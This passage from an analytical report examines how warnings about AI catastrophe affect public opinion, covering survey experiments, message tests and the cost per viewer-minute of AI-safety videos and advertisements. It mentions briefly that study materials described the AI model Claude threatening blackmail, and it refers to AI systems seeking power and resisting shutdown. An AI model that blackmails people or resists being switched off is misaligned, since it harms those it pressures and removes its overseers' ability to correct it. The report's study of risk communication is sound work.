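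People in the neutral groups, who read harmless explainers, liked AI slightly more afterward. Compared with those groups, the Doomsday packet lowered people's view of AI's effect on society by about half a point, so the before-and-after figure of 0.40 was, if anything, too small.

The last column matters most for campaigners, but its before-and-after comparison is badly misleading. Fear of losing control seems to have fallen in every group, including the one that read about AI blackmailing people, probably because Hou and colleagues asked different questions the second time. Before reading, participants rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off, and fewer agreed. Agreement fell least in the Doomsday group, which suggests that the warnings did make people more afraid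 of losing control.

This is only a hint, because Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison. They also excluded everyone who failed a reading quiz, which removed 3 of the 100 Doomsday readers but 38 of the 200 people who read about language models in plain wording, so the remaining groups may have differed somewhat.

### Newcomers and experts

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the president of MIRI, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event. They had chosen to attend, which makes them very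 different from a paid survey panel.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50 to 70 percent. The average rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The change in the median looks larger because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in jumps. Most of the audience, 61 percent, picked the same range both times.

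This audience was already worried. In another survey, in 2023, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5 percent to almost the same question, though Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised the audience's answers. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That left little room for the talk to increase agreement, which was 96 percent afterwards.

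Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This is encouraging because newcomers are the main audience for a public campaign. But the result rests on nine people, and newcomers who choose to spend an evening hearing about human extinction are unlikely to be typical.

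Two details of the survey also make the pattern less certain. Kestin and Soares waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known beforehand, and someone who had just changed her mind might well decide that she had known very little. Also, 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the remaining answers make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

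In the survey of 111 researchers, mostly academics, Field tested whether a short reading changed their views. Each read one of four randomly assigned passages: a summary of the problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. They rated nine statements before and after reading, including one about whether people overstate catastrophic risks.

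Participants became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passages had about the same effect as the WIRED article. Some objected to the reasoning. One wrote that anyone scientifically minded knows you can't predict the future by extending a line on a graph. This objection is a problem for campaigners whose case for short timelines relies on such extrapolation.

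Field takes the result as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews, but the experiment could also have been too small to show an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, roughly 22 per passage, which would make an effect the size of the one Hoes and Gilardi found almost impossible to detect. The result is slight evidence against Field's own suggestion that better explanations would win sceptics over, though one short passage can't explain much.

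### Whether anyone understood the argument

None of these studies measured understanding as an outcome. Hoes and Gilardi asked what people believed about AI, and the Observatory asked for a list, a percentage and a level of concern. A participant could score highly on all of these after learning only that AI is dangerous.

Hou and colleagues came closest to testing understanding, with a nine-question multiple-choice reading quiz that they used only to decide whose answers to keep. Of the 100 Doomsday readers, 97 got at least seven questions right, which shows that ordinary people can take in the basic facts of a long warning. Most of the questions were about details, such as what the AI model Claude had threatened to reveal in its blackmail message. Two dealt with the argument itself, covering what "goal drift" means and how an AI might seek power. Someone could answer both correctly just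 after reading the text and still be unable to explain why a machine with a harmless goal would resist being switched off.

At Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked how confident people were in their estimates. Confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among people who had known little. Kestin and Soares think this reflects greater clarity. They may be right, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can also make people feel they understand something they can't explain. Kestin and Soares could easily have checked by asking the audience to write two sentences on why turning off a dangerous AI might fail, and having someone mark the answers without knowing which were written before the talk and which after.

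ControlAI is concerned about half-measures. The experiments give some reason to think that warnings make people more worried, but no reason yet to think that they make people less likely to be satisfied with a weak law.

### How long the effects last

Evidence on how long the effects last has to come from other political subjects. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or one of five real opinion articles, on subjects such as Amtrak, a flat tax and climate. Participants gave their views immediately, then again after ten and thirty days.

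Readers moved towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, if 50 percent of people who had read nothing agreed with a policy, roughly 65 percent of readers would. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. Yale News reports that the gap between readers and non-readers shrank by about half in the first ten days and then barely changed up to day thirty.

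Coppock and colleagues also tested four of the articles on 2,181 influential people, including journalists and congressional staff. A later list of corrections, *Errata*, gives the average effects as 0.52 standard deviations for the public and 0.28 for these elites. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread.) The comparison is imperfect because the public read one article that the elites did not, but it fits the Harvard result, where the people who knew least changed their views most. Campaigners who prefer to brief legislators can expect the same amount of argument to persuade them less than it would the public, though each legislator has as much influence as a great many voters.

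An opinion article may be an unusually good case. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, pooled 18 experiments on many subjects and measured persistence as a simple ratio:

persistence = effect after about ten days ÷ effect straight afterwards

On average, about half of the effect lasted, but the share varied enormously across the studies by other researchers that Coppock reviews. In one, a news story raised cynicism about politics by 0.44 points, but the effect fell to 0.02 within a week. In another, a story about regulating hog farms moved support by 24 percentage points, and the effect was 25 points three weeks later.

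Coppock explains the difference with a small model. A person's answer to a survey question is a weighted sum of the considerations they have in mind:

answer = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Each *c* is a consideration, such as "AI helps doctors" or "AI companies are reckless", and each *w* is the weight the person gives it. A message can work by framing, which makes people give more weight to something they already think. That weight tends to return to its earlier level as other things come to mind. A message can also supply information, which adds a new *c* to the sum for as long as the person remembers it. In the 18 experiments, the effects of information lasted longer than those of framing.

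If the same is true of AI, the effect of a frightening reminder should fade faster than the effect of explaining something the audience didn't know, such as why a machine would resist shutdown. That favours formats long enough to explain an argument. It also means a campaign's first contact with a person may have more effect than its fifth, because by then the person already knows the information in the warning.

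Some of the effect that fades early may not have been persuasion, because people who exaggerate to please a researcher have less reason to do so ten days later. In that case, the remaining effect accurately measures what the message did. If the quarter-point effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments halved like the average one, it would be about an eighth of a point by the second week. Even the best of this research stops at a month, but campaigners who hope to change a law in two or three years need to know how much of the effect is left after a year.

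### What happens outside the survey

In the experiments, warnings raised concern for at least a few minutes among members of the public who had agreed to read them. Campaigners have to persuade people who haven't agreed to read anything, and studies of newspapers suggest that this is much harder. Coppock and colleagues describe two experiments in which people could choose whether to read the news they received at home. In one, Gerber and colleagues sent people in Virginia a free newspaper and found little change in their knowledge or opinions about political events, though support for the Democratic candidate for governor rose. In the other, Jerit and colleagues tested news articles both in a laboratory, where they had large effects on some attitudes, and in ordinary life, where only one of 17 outcomes, an attitude, clearly changed. Coppock and colleagues point out that many people may not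 have read what arrived. That could explain the weak effects even if the articles were persuasive, but a campaigner who pays to deliver a message faces the same problem.

No one has shown that a warning moves AI up a person's list of political priorities. The Harvard question used the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, but someone can agree with it and still vote based on the cost of living. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other social issues were and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article analyses only beliefs about AI. The answers about other issues and the petition would be more useful to a campaign than another measure of worry, because they are closer to what people do.

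There is no experiment on repetition either. ControlAI's plan depends on it, but every study of AI warnings here tested warnings given in a single sitting. Repeated warnings might have small effects that add up to lasting concern, or they might bore people. A researcher could find out by sending one group a warning every week for two months, sending another group articles on another subject, and surveying both groups six months later. The follow-up need not be expensive, since Coppock and colleagues paid participants a dollar per survey and 69 percent answered again after a month.

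## Tests of which warnings people find most compelling

Campaigners can't learn which warning to use from experiments that compare a warning with no warning. The best-known attempt to compare warnings with each other is *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025 by Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They asked 1,063 Americans to choose among 18 short messages. Warnings about jobs and children did best, and warnings about extinction did worst.

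### How the Seismic test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random. Respondents picked the most and least compelling of the four, thinking about what would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

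Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, so any given message came up 60 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times per person and about 3,500 times in the whole survey. A simple way to score a message is:

score = 100 × (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

The table shows four invented messages. If everybody chose at random, each message would be the favourite and the least favourite a quarter of the time each, and would score zero.

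| Message | Times shown | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 1,225 (35%) | 525 (15%) | +20 |
| B | 3,500 | 350 (10%) | 350 (10%) | 0 |
| C | 3,500 | 1,400 (40%) | 1,400 (40%) | 0 |
| D | 3,500 | 525 (15%) | 1,225 (35%) | −20 |

B and C get the same score, although hardly anyone feels strongly about B, while many people strongly like C and many strongly dislike it. A campaign that needs a small number of committed people might do better with C than with A.

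Forcing people to choose between statements solves a problem with rating them one at a time, which is that people tend to approve of all of them. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84 percent called the risk of losing control serious and wanted Congress to deal with it, and 82 percent said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. These figures are too close together to help anyone decide what to put in an advertisement.

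MaxDiff scores have the drawback of being purely relative. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of the 18 messages add up to zero, and some must be negative even if every message would make people act. Results also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of voters would ban local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but only 38 percent would when the alternative came with safety rules. Extinction was tested against jobs and children, which are about the hardest topics to beat.

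### What the ranking can support

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also scored very well, and the scores of the three messages on that theme varied least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, while respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling.

The mental health result came largely from one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged zero. If, for example, two messages average zero and a third scores −30, the theme scores −10, and a reader of the chart would conclude that people don't care about mental health. Three messages are very few for judging a whole subject, even with over a thousand respondents, which is plenty for measuring reactions to a single message.

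Trippenbach and colleagues also state their main finding too strongly. In their abstract, they call extinction the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but in their results it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications practitioner's proposal for a messaging toolkit on AI safety, repeats the claim that extinction did worst in every group, though it also points out that the test comes from a single report arguing for one strategy.

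The researchers kept the messages similar in length, so the test measured their appeal as slogans. Equal length was fair in one way, but it put the extinction message at a disadvantage. Everybody already knows what losing a job means, while a warning about extinction has to explain why a machine would resist its makers, and a single sentence has no room for that.

The survey also didn't measure action, since respondents only said what would move them. The focus groups give some reason to doubt those answers, particularly for jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

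### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people cling to their existing worldview and play down the threat. If the theory explained the ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have failed, but they did better than messages about inequality, which need not involve death. Focus group participants also repeatedly brought up the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, when they talked about children. A defender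 of the theory could reply that extinction threatens the reader's own life and those deaths do not.

A simpler explanation is that people have other worries. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 percent of the public agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority and 26 percent disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing (mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed) was that other things mattered more, especially climate change. The survey doesn't rule out defence mechanisms, since few people would report their own, but people who say climate change is more urgent aren't obviously avoiding the thought of catastrophe.

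80,000 Hours tells its readers that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If that length starts at one hour, nine doublings over three years would bring it to 512 hours. Someone who sees it go from one hour to two in the first four months, and expects another hour every four months after that, would predict only ten. People are bad at estimating exponential growth, and a forecast based on it can feel absurd to them.

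If the sum were the obstacle, though, telling people the answer should help. Menon and Zhang tried something close to this in March 2024, as UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes. They randomly assigned people to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. Those who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. They may not have believed the date. Whatever the reason, the result is bad news for campaigners whose main addition to an old warning is that time is short. It suggests that even warnings about jobs, the theme that tested best, may not become more alarming when the threat is near.

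Many people worry more about others than about themselves, which counts against the third explanation, that people need a personal connection. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2021, 69 percent of Americans thought AI might harm future generations and 51 percent thought it might harm them personally. Clearer Thinking studied 16 concerns about AI and also found that people were more concerned about society than about their own lives. The "World Guardians", one of the two groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilise, worry a great deal about future generations but feel fairly safe at work.

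People who worry about future generations may not act on that worry. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) takes roughly this view, arguing that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's impact in their own lives.

Nuclear war is the obvious counterexample to all three explanations, and Trippenbach and colleagues address it in a footnote. They accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected opinion and policy, but argue that nuclear war was not abstract because two cities had been destroyed, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and many millions of people remembered the firebombing of the Second World War.

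This is a reasonable argument for the third explanation, but it weakens the first, because a film about mass death should have triggered the same defences whether or not viewers remembered the war. It also uses "personal experience" loosely, since Americans under 38 in 1983 had been born after the war and the firebombed cities were in Europe and Asia. Those viewers had proof that such a thing could happen. If such proof is enough, campaigners don't have to wait until AI harms each voter personally.

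### Tests that agree, and one that found a way round

The best support for the Seismic ranking comes from a British trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the researchers registered their plans in advance and, in March 2026, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. They then measured the adults' willingness to act. Extinction came last, with 14 points out of 100, though we can't tell from that score alone how far it trailed the others.

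This trial avoids some of the weaknesses of MaxDiff. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to have different groups read about different harms, so nobody would have to choose a favourite. With eight groups, about 430 people would have read about each harm. Participants also read more than a slogan, which makes it harder to attribute the Seismic result to short messages alone. The lab acknowledged that the project could fail because messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

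Results for other themes vary more between tests. Inequality did badly in the Seismic test, but in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the two statements with the highest net agreement among American voters claimed that AI works against the working man and serves to install a rich and powerful elite. This may be because the survey asked people whether they agreed with each statement rather than asking them to choose between statements, and because the statement combined inequality with work and dignity. Campaigners who dropped inequality because of the Seismic results might therefore lose a strong message.

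Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the most useful source on how to make warnings of AI catastrophe believable. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines work. The firm ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

The first script moved from present problems to catastrophic risk, and relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with a simple account of the Hugging Face hacks. Most participants had never heard of the hacks, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

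Most people have no personal connection with Hugging Face, so the result fits the idea that people lacked proof. But the test doesn't isolate that explanation, because Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Any of these changes could have helped, and focus groups are too small and involve too much discussion to give precise estimates.

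### Whether a viral warning refutes the ranking

In September 2026 an extinction warning got more attention than almost any message about jobs or children. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 125 million views, according to Mint, and IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* notes that the line about AI killing everyone was the one that spread.

This counts against part of the Seismic argument. Trippenbach and colleagues say that diffuse or long-term threats don't easily capture attention. They cite search data showing that people rarely searched for "AI extinction", while searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of Adam Raine's death. Anyone who counts the few searches in 2025 as evidence against extinction warnings must also count a hundred million views in 2026 as evidence for them.

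Elsewhere in the same article, though, they predict that a bold message will catch the public's attention but that most people will then dismiss it. The views on Coxon's post are consistent with that prediction, because a view doesn't show that anyone believed the warning or acted on it. In 2024, researchers tested climate messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries and found that gloomy messages were shared the most but prompted the least action.

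Coxon's warning also had advantages over an anonymous sentence in a survey. He had quit before any of his shares vested, so he was harder to dismiss as a salesman than the company heads in the first Engagious script. He also described a near-term threat, saying "by the end of the decade", and he posted after the Hugging Face hacks. The Seismic ranking comes from an October 2025 survey, before all of this. It may still hold, but people's responses could have changed since then.

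### Familiar harms and the laws they lead to

A campaign on familiar harms may win supporters who then press for the wrong laws, but Trippenbach and colleagues think it can still lead to laws against catastrophe. They expect pressure from many groups to create "policy demand", as happened when worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one environmental agenda. Public anger over suicides linked to chatbots, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same rules and institutions against larger dangers.

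ControlAI's worry about half-measures applies here, and Trippenbach and colleagues largely concede it. They warn that campaigns could get no further than age limits or parental controls that calm the public without giving governments any new capacity.

Job loss, the theme that wins the most support, may also lead to the least useful laws. The worked example of spillover concerns suicides, where the remedy is a safer AI. People afraid for their jobs are more likely to want retraining, a jobs guarantee or a basic income. The Argument found that voters would support a jobs guarantee and a basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. None of these policies would stop a company from building superintelligence, and a basic income might make it easier by removing a reason to object.

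Safety testing carries over better, but it can leave a large gap. 80,000 Hours points out that the leading companies already use models internally that are more capable than anything the public can buy. A law requiring tests before a product goes on sale would protect children from a chatbot but would not cover those internal models. Campaigners who appeal to familiar harms would therefore have to fight over the details of each law when most of their supporters may feel they have already won.

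Starting with familiar harms also takes longer. Suppose a campaign needs two years to win laws on those harms and two more to extend them to superintelligence, while a direct campaign about extinction needs only two years. If the chance of still being in time halves every three years, it is about 40 percent for the indirect campaign and 63 percent for the direct one. To be the better choice, the indirect campaign would have to be about 1.6 times as likely as the direct one to succeed, given enough time. The message tests make that quite plausible but don't establish it, because none of them tracked whether a message led to a law.

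80,000 Hours advises people who fear extinction to say so, but this advice is for people who are already worried and are writing to a politician. Seismic and Social Change Lab tested what would move people who aren't yet involved, so their results needn't contradict it. A campaign could in principle recruit with one theme and lobby with another. But somebody who joined because of her daughter's chatbot can't honestly tell her representative that she fears superintelligence unless the campaign has since explained that risk to her. Engagious recommends an order that tries to explain it in one sitting, starting with present harms, then describing a real incident, and then turning to future catastrophe. This takes several minutes of somebody's attention, which is available in a focus group but mostly not on social media.

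How much the choice of warning matters depends on the law a campaign wants. Participants in the first Engagious round supported all six policies they heard about, including a kill switch and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For measures like these, a campaign can leave out extinction and lose very little support. Support for a halt is harder to win. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, they preferred the standards by 66 to 21 percent. A halt could also put a lot of people out of work, which would give supporters who joined to protect their jobs good reason to oppose it.

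## What videos, advertisements and creators reach, and at what cost

The cost of getting people to watch a campaign's warning varies enormously. 80,000 Hours paid about 11 cents for each hour that people spent watching its first long film about AI on YouTube, while an hour of viewing bought through YouTube advertisements costs about $7. Campaigners have a fair idea of these costs, but hardly any have measured what the viewing led to.

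### The price of a minute

One of the first public comparisons is Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025). GiveWell is a charity evaluator that judges health charities by how much good they do per dollar, and Abramovitch and Chen wanted something similar for YouTube channels about AI safety. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × *Q*a × *Q*f × *Q*m

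The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes, where one viewer-minute is one minute of video watched by one person. The rest are judgments:

- *Q*a is the value of the audience. A random person from anywhere in the world counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion.
- *Q*f is fidelity, which here means how well a video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has made YouTube videos about AI safety for about ten years. If you would swap two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
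- *Q*m is alignment of message. It runs from 1, for the message you most want people to hear, to −1 for its exact opposite.

Abramovitch and Chen then divide by the cost of the videos. They count unpaid work at its market rate, so that videos don't seem cheaper just because their creators don't pay themselves, and subtract any income from advertising and sponsors.

A commenter applied the first half of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute fictional film about superintelligence with 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, the total is 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. The film won a $20,000 prize. If that covered its production costs, each dollar bought about 228 viewer-minutes.

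Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best value came from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes and from two channels that earn money, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution. By comparison, a dollar spent on promoting a YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement buys about 8 unadjusted viewer-minutes, and paying people the world's average wage would buy 10.

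The gap between channels and advertisements is smaller than it looks, because the figures for channels include the quality factors. A channel whose quality factors multiply to 12, as Miles's do, scores 300 with only 25 unadjusted minutes per dollar. But the advertising prices leave out the cost of making the advertisement.

### How much the ranking depends on judgment

Abramovitch set the weights after watching many of the videos and discussing them with Chen. He also asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Four of these people worked in AI safety, and he met the rest mostly at gatherings in San Francisco. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch therefore gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, an animation channel, a weight of 4.

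That scoring method is reasonable for recruitment, since a computer science student may go on to work on the problem. It makes much less sense for a campaign that needs voters, because the student's vote counts no more than anyone else's.

*Writing Doom*'s score depends heavily on the weights chosen. Its score of 228 would rise to about 1,370 with Miles's audience weight and half his fidelity weight, and fall to 23 with the overall weight of 0.1 that Abramovitch gave to one TikTok channel.

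The ranking of the channels also changes. Michaël Trazzi, who runs that TikTok channel, mostly posts clips from other people's interviews. His corrected viewing figures and Abramovitch's estimate of his costs give about 160 plain viewer-minutes per dollar. For Miles, Abramovitch originally estimated 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar. The table compares the two under different weights.

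| Weights applied | Trazzi's clips, per dollar | Miles's videos, per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 32 |
| Abramovitch's for both (0.1 and 12) | 16 | 379 |
| Trazzi's for his own clips (1), Abramovitch's for Miles (12) | 160 | 379 |
| As in the row above, but every viewer counts as 1 | 54 | 32 |

Miles is more than 20 times better value than Trazzi on Abramovitch's weights, but Trazzi is ahead if all viewers count equally. Trazzi scored his own work, and he halved the score after another commenter called it too generous. Abramovitch and Chen invite readers to copy their spreadsheet and enter their own numbers. A reader who thinks, like Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI is a normal technology could enter a negative *Q*m, and the channels that had scored best would then score as the most harmful.

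The viewing and cost figures were also too uncertain for differences of two or three times between channels to mean much. The first version of the spreadsheet gave Trazzi's clips 18 minutes per dollar. Miles replied that its figures for his videos were 12 to 15 times too low, because Abramovitch had left out the ones he made for another channel, Computerphile, and had put his costs at $1 million when his grants came to about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. When creators didn't send data, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33 percent of each video, but viewers of Trazzi's most popular podcasts watched about 12 percent.

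### Whether minutes are worth counting

People can watch a video without learning from it. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube collects no data on whether viewers understood a video. Abramovitch largely agrees. He says he wants spending on videos to get people to think, change careers, protest and write to the government, and he uses minutes as an imperfect proxy for engagement.

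In surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, an average of 22 percent of people changed their minds about AI as an extinction risk and kept the new view. The Observatory's founder applies that rate to its media audience and estimates that its work changed the minds of about 1.8 million people. But the rate comes from paid participants, and the audience estimates rely mostly on circulation figures, which include many people who buy a newspaper but never read the article about AI.

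Trazzi prefers to count what viewers do. The main example in his *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) is a Siliconversations YouTube video about emailing politicians with ControlAI's online tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A video Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, as far as Trazzi could learn, led to far fewer emails, which would be fewer than one for every 700 views.

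This is the best evidence that a large audience can be worth less than a small one, though the difference partly reflects the videos' different purposes. Siliconversations spent the whole video asking people to send an email. Trazzi accepts that other videos may start a career change that takes years, which a count of emails would miss. The emails may not achieve much. At the rate lgonza estimated for ControlAI's British subscribers, 2,000 emails would win one or two signatures from parliamentarians.

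The argument about short clips is really about whether a viewer's hundredth minute is worth as much as the first. One commenter would prefer 100 million people watching a two-minute introduction to 4 million watching for an hour, even though the hour-long video adds up to more minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but was fairly sure he would take 5 or 6 million hour-long viewers over the 100 million. Suppose the value of a viewing grows as minutes^*a*. Taking 5.5 million as the middle of his range, his preference makes sense only if

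5.5 × 60^*a* > 100 × 2^*a*

which requires *a* to be above about 0.85. In other words, he thinks that doubling the time someone watches makes the viewing at least 80 percent more valuable. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suggests the logarithm of the minutes instead. If the value is ln(1 + minutes), the 100 million short viewings are worth nearly seven times as much as the 4 million long ones. With the same data, then, one of them should pay for films and the other for clips.

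Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, says that a short-form view earns 10 to 100 times less from advertising than a long-form one. Ten minutes of a long video is 20 times as long as a 30-second clip, so advertisers seem to pay very roughly in proportion to time, which is closer to Abramovitch's view. But advertisers want sales, and a campaign may get something else from a clip. One commenter thinks the main benefit is that the platform then shows the viewer more videos about AI safety. Abramovitch asks people who defend clips when they last took action because of a video under a minute long.

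Dividing by cost also lowers the ranking of channels with expensive production. Trazzi was surprised that Rational Animations ranked only eighth, because he thinks its production is among the best on the list. Abramovitch replied that it spends more than all the others combined, about $4.4 million in total, and that it ranks eighth even without the quality factors. He didn't mean this as a criticism. But Chen notes that 80,000 Hours' channel, AI in Context, spent over $100,000 on one video when others spent $10,000 to $20,000, and it was still good value.

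The analysis mostly covers channels that survived. Another commenter pointed out that a funder considering a new channel needs to include the cost of those that failed. Abramovitch also calculated average costs, and the next dollar may buy less than the average. The host of the show Doom Debates objected that the analysis undervalues young channels because their audiences are still growing. Abramovitch prefers to measure what has already happened, because every creator would predict growth. Short timelines are another reason to do so, since viewers who arrive in five years may be too late.

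### The AI in Context films

AI in Context released two long films in 2025. The first dramatised the AI 2027 scenario, and 80,000 Hours had expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. The second, known as MechaHitler, was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. The table gives figures as of December 2025 and uses 80,000 Hours' own range of estimates to convert them into the cost of providing as much value as an hour spent reading the organisation's website.

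| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per website-hour, if a viewing hour is worth 1/3 | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per website-hour, if a viewing hour is worth 1/300 | $33 | $117 |

80,000 Hours gives such a wide range because YouTube viewers are less likely than readers to be its target audience and probably pay less attention, but most of them would never have found the organisation otherwise. It says that even at 1/300 the films cost no more than other programmes it considers worthwhile. But that standard comes from an organisation that mainly helps people change careers, and nobody has worked out what a viewing hour is worth to a campaign for a law.

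The films show that a campaign can get a big audience quickly. They took about 9 and 11 weeks to make, and the project's manager said in the comments that, given short timelines, an average of more than three months per video would seem too slow. Spending more wouldn't necessarily produce many more films, because the team's main bottleneck is writing good scripts. Other groups may also struggle to repeat the result. 80,000 Hours promoted the first film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and it thinks the topic was probably a major reason for the film's success. The second film cost slightly more but got less than a third of the views.

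80,000 Hours says it lacks good data on who is watching the films or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It also hasn't decided what it wants viewers to do. It reports that 97.3 percent of the ratings on the first film were likes, which shows that people enjoyed it. The average view lasted about nine minutes, long enough to explain why a machine might resist being switched off, but one critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the first film made no argument at all.

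### Advertisements in five states

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, began a much more expensive campaign in February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million on "Protect What's Human", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina alone, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026).

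Those figures are budgets and don't show how many people watched. At the YouTube price of 8 viewer-minutes per dollar, $8 million would buy about 64 million viewer-minutes. The AI 2027 film got 84 million for $160,000. Television prices are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that FLI was paying perhaps 60 times as much per viewer-minute.

It may have had good reason to, because an advertiser can choose which state to reach, while the makers of a popular YouTube film can't control where it is watched. A viewer in Norway can't write to a senator from Maine as a constituent. When a commenter argued that people who see advertisements are less valuable to reach because they haven't chosen to watch, Chen agreed that they are less engaged. That is a serious drawback for recruitment, but public education needs to reach some of those people, because a campaign that reaches only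 those who look for videos about AI will miss most voters.

The advertisements also barely cover the danger that worries FLI most. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs describes two 60-second advertisements. In one, the narrator wonders whether the next generation will be able to think for themselves and says machines can't raise children. The other celebrates the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. None of the lines Combs quotes mentions extinction or superintelligence.

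No one is known to have measured the campaign's effect on opinion. If a measurement found more support for regulation in the five states, that would be a success for FLI, but it wouldn't show that anyone there had learned how people could lose control of AI.

### Sponsoring and training creators

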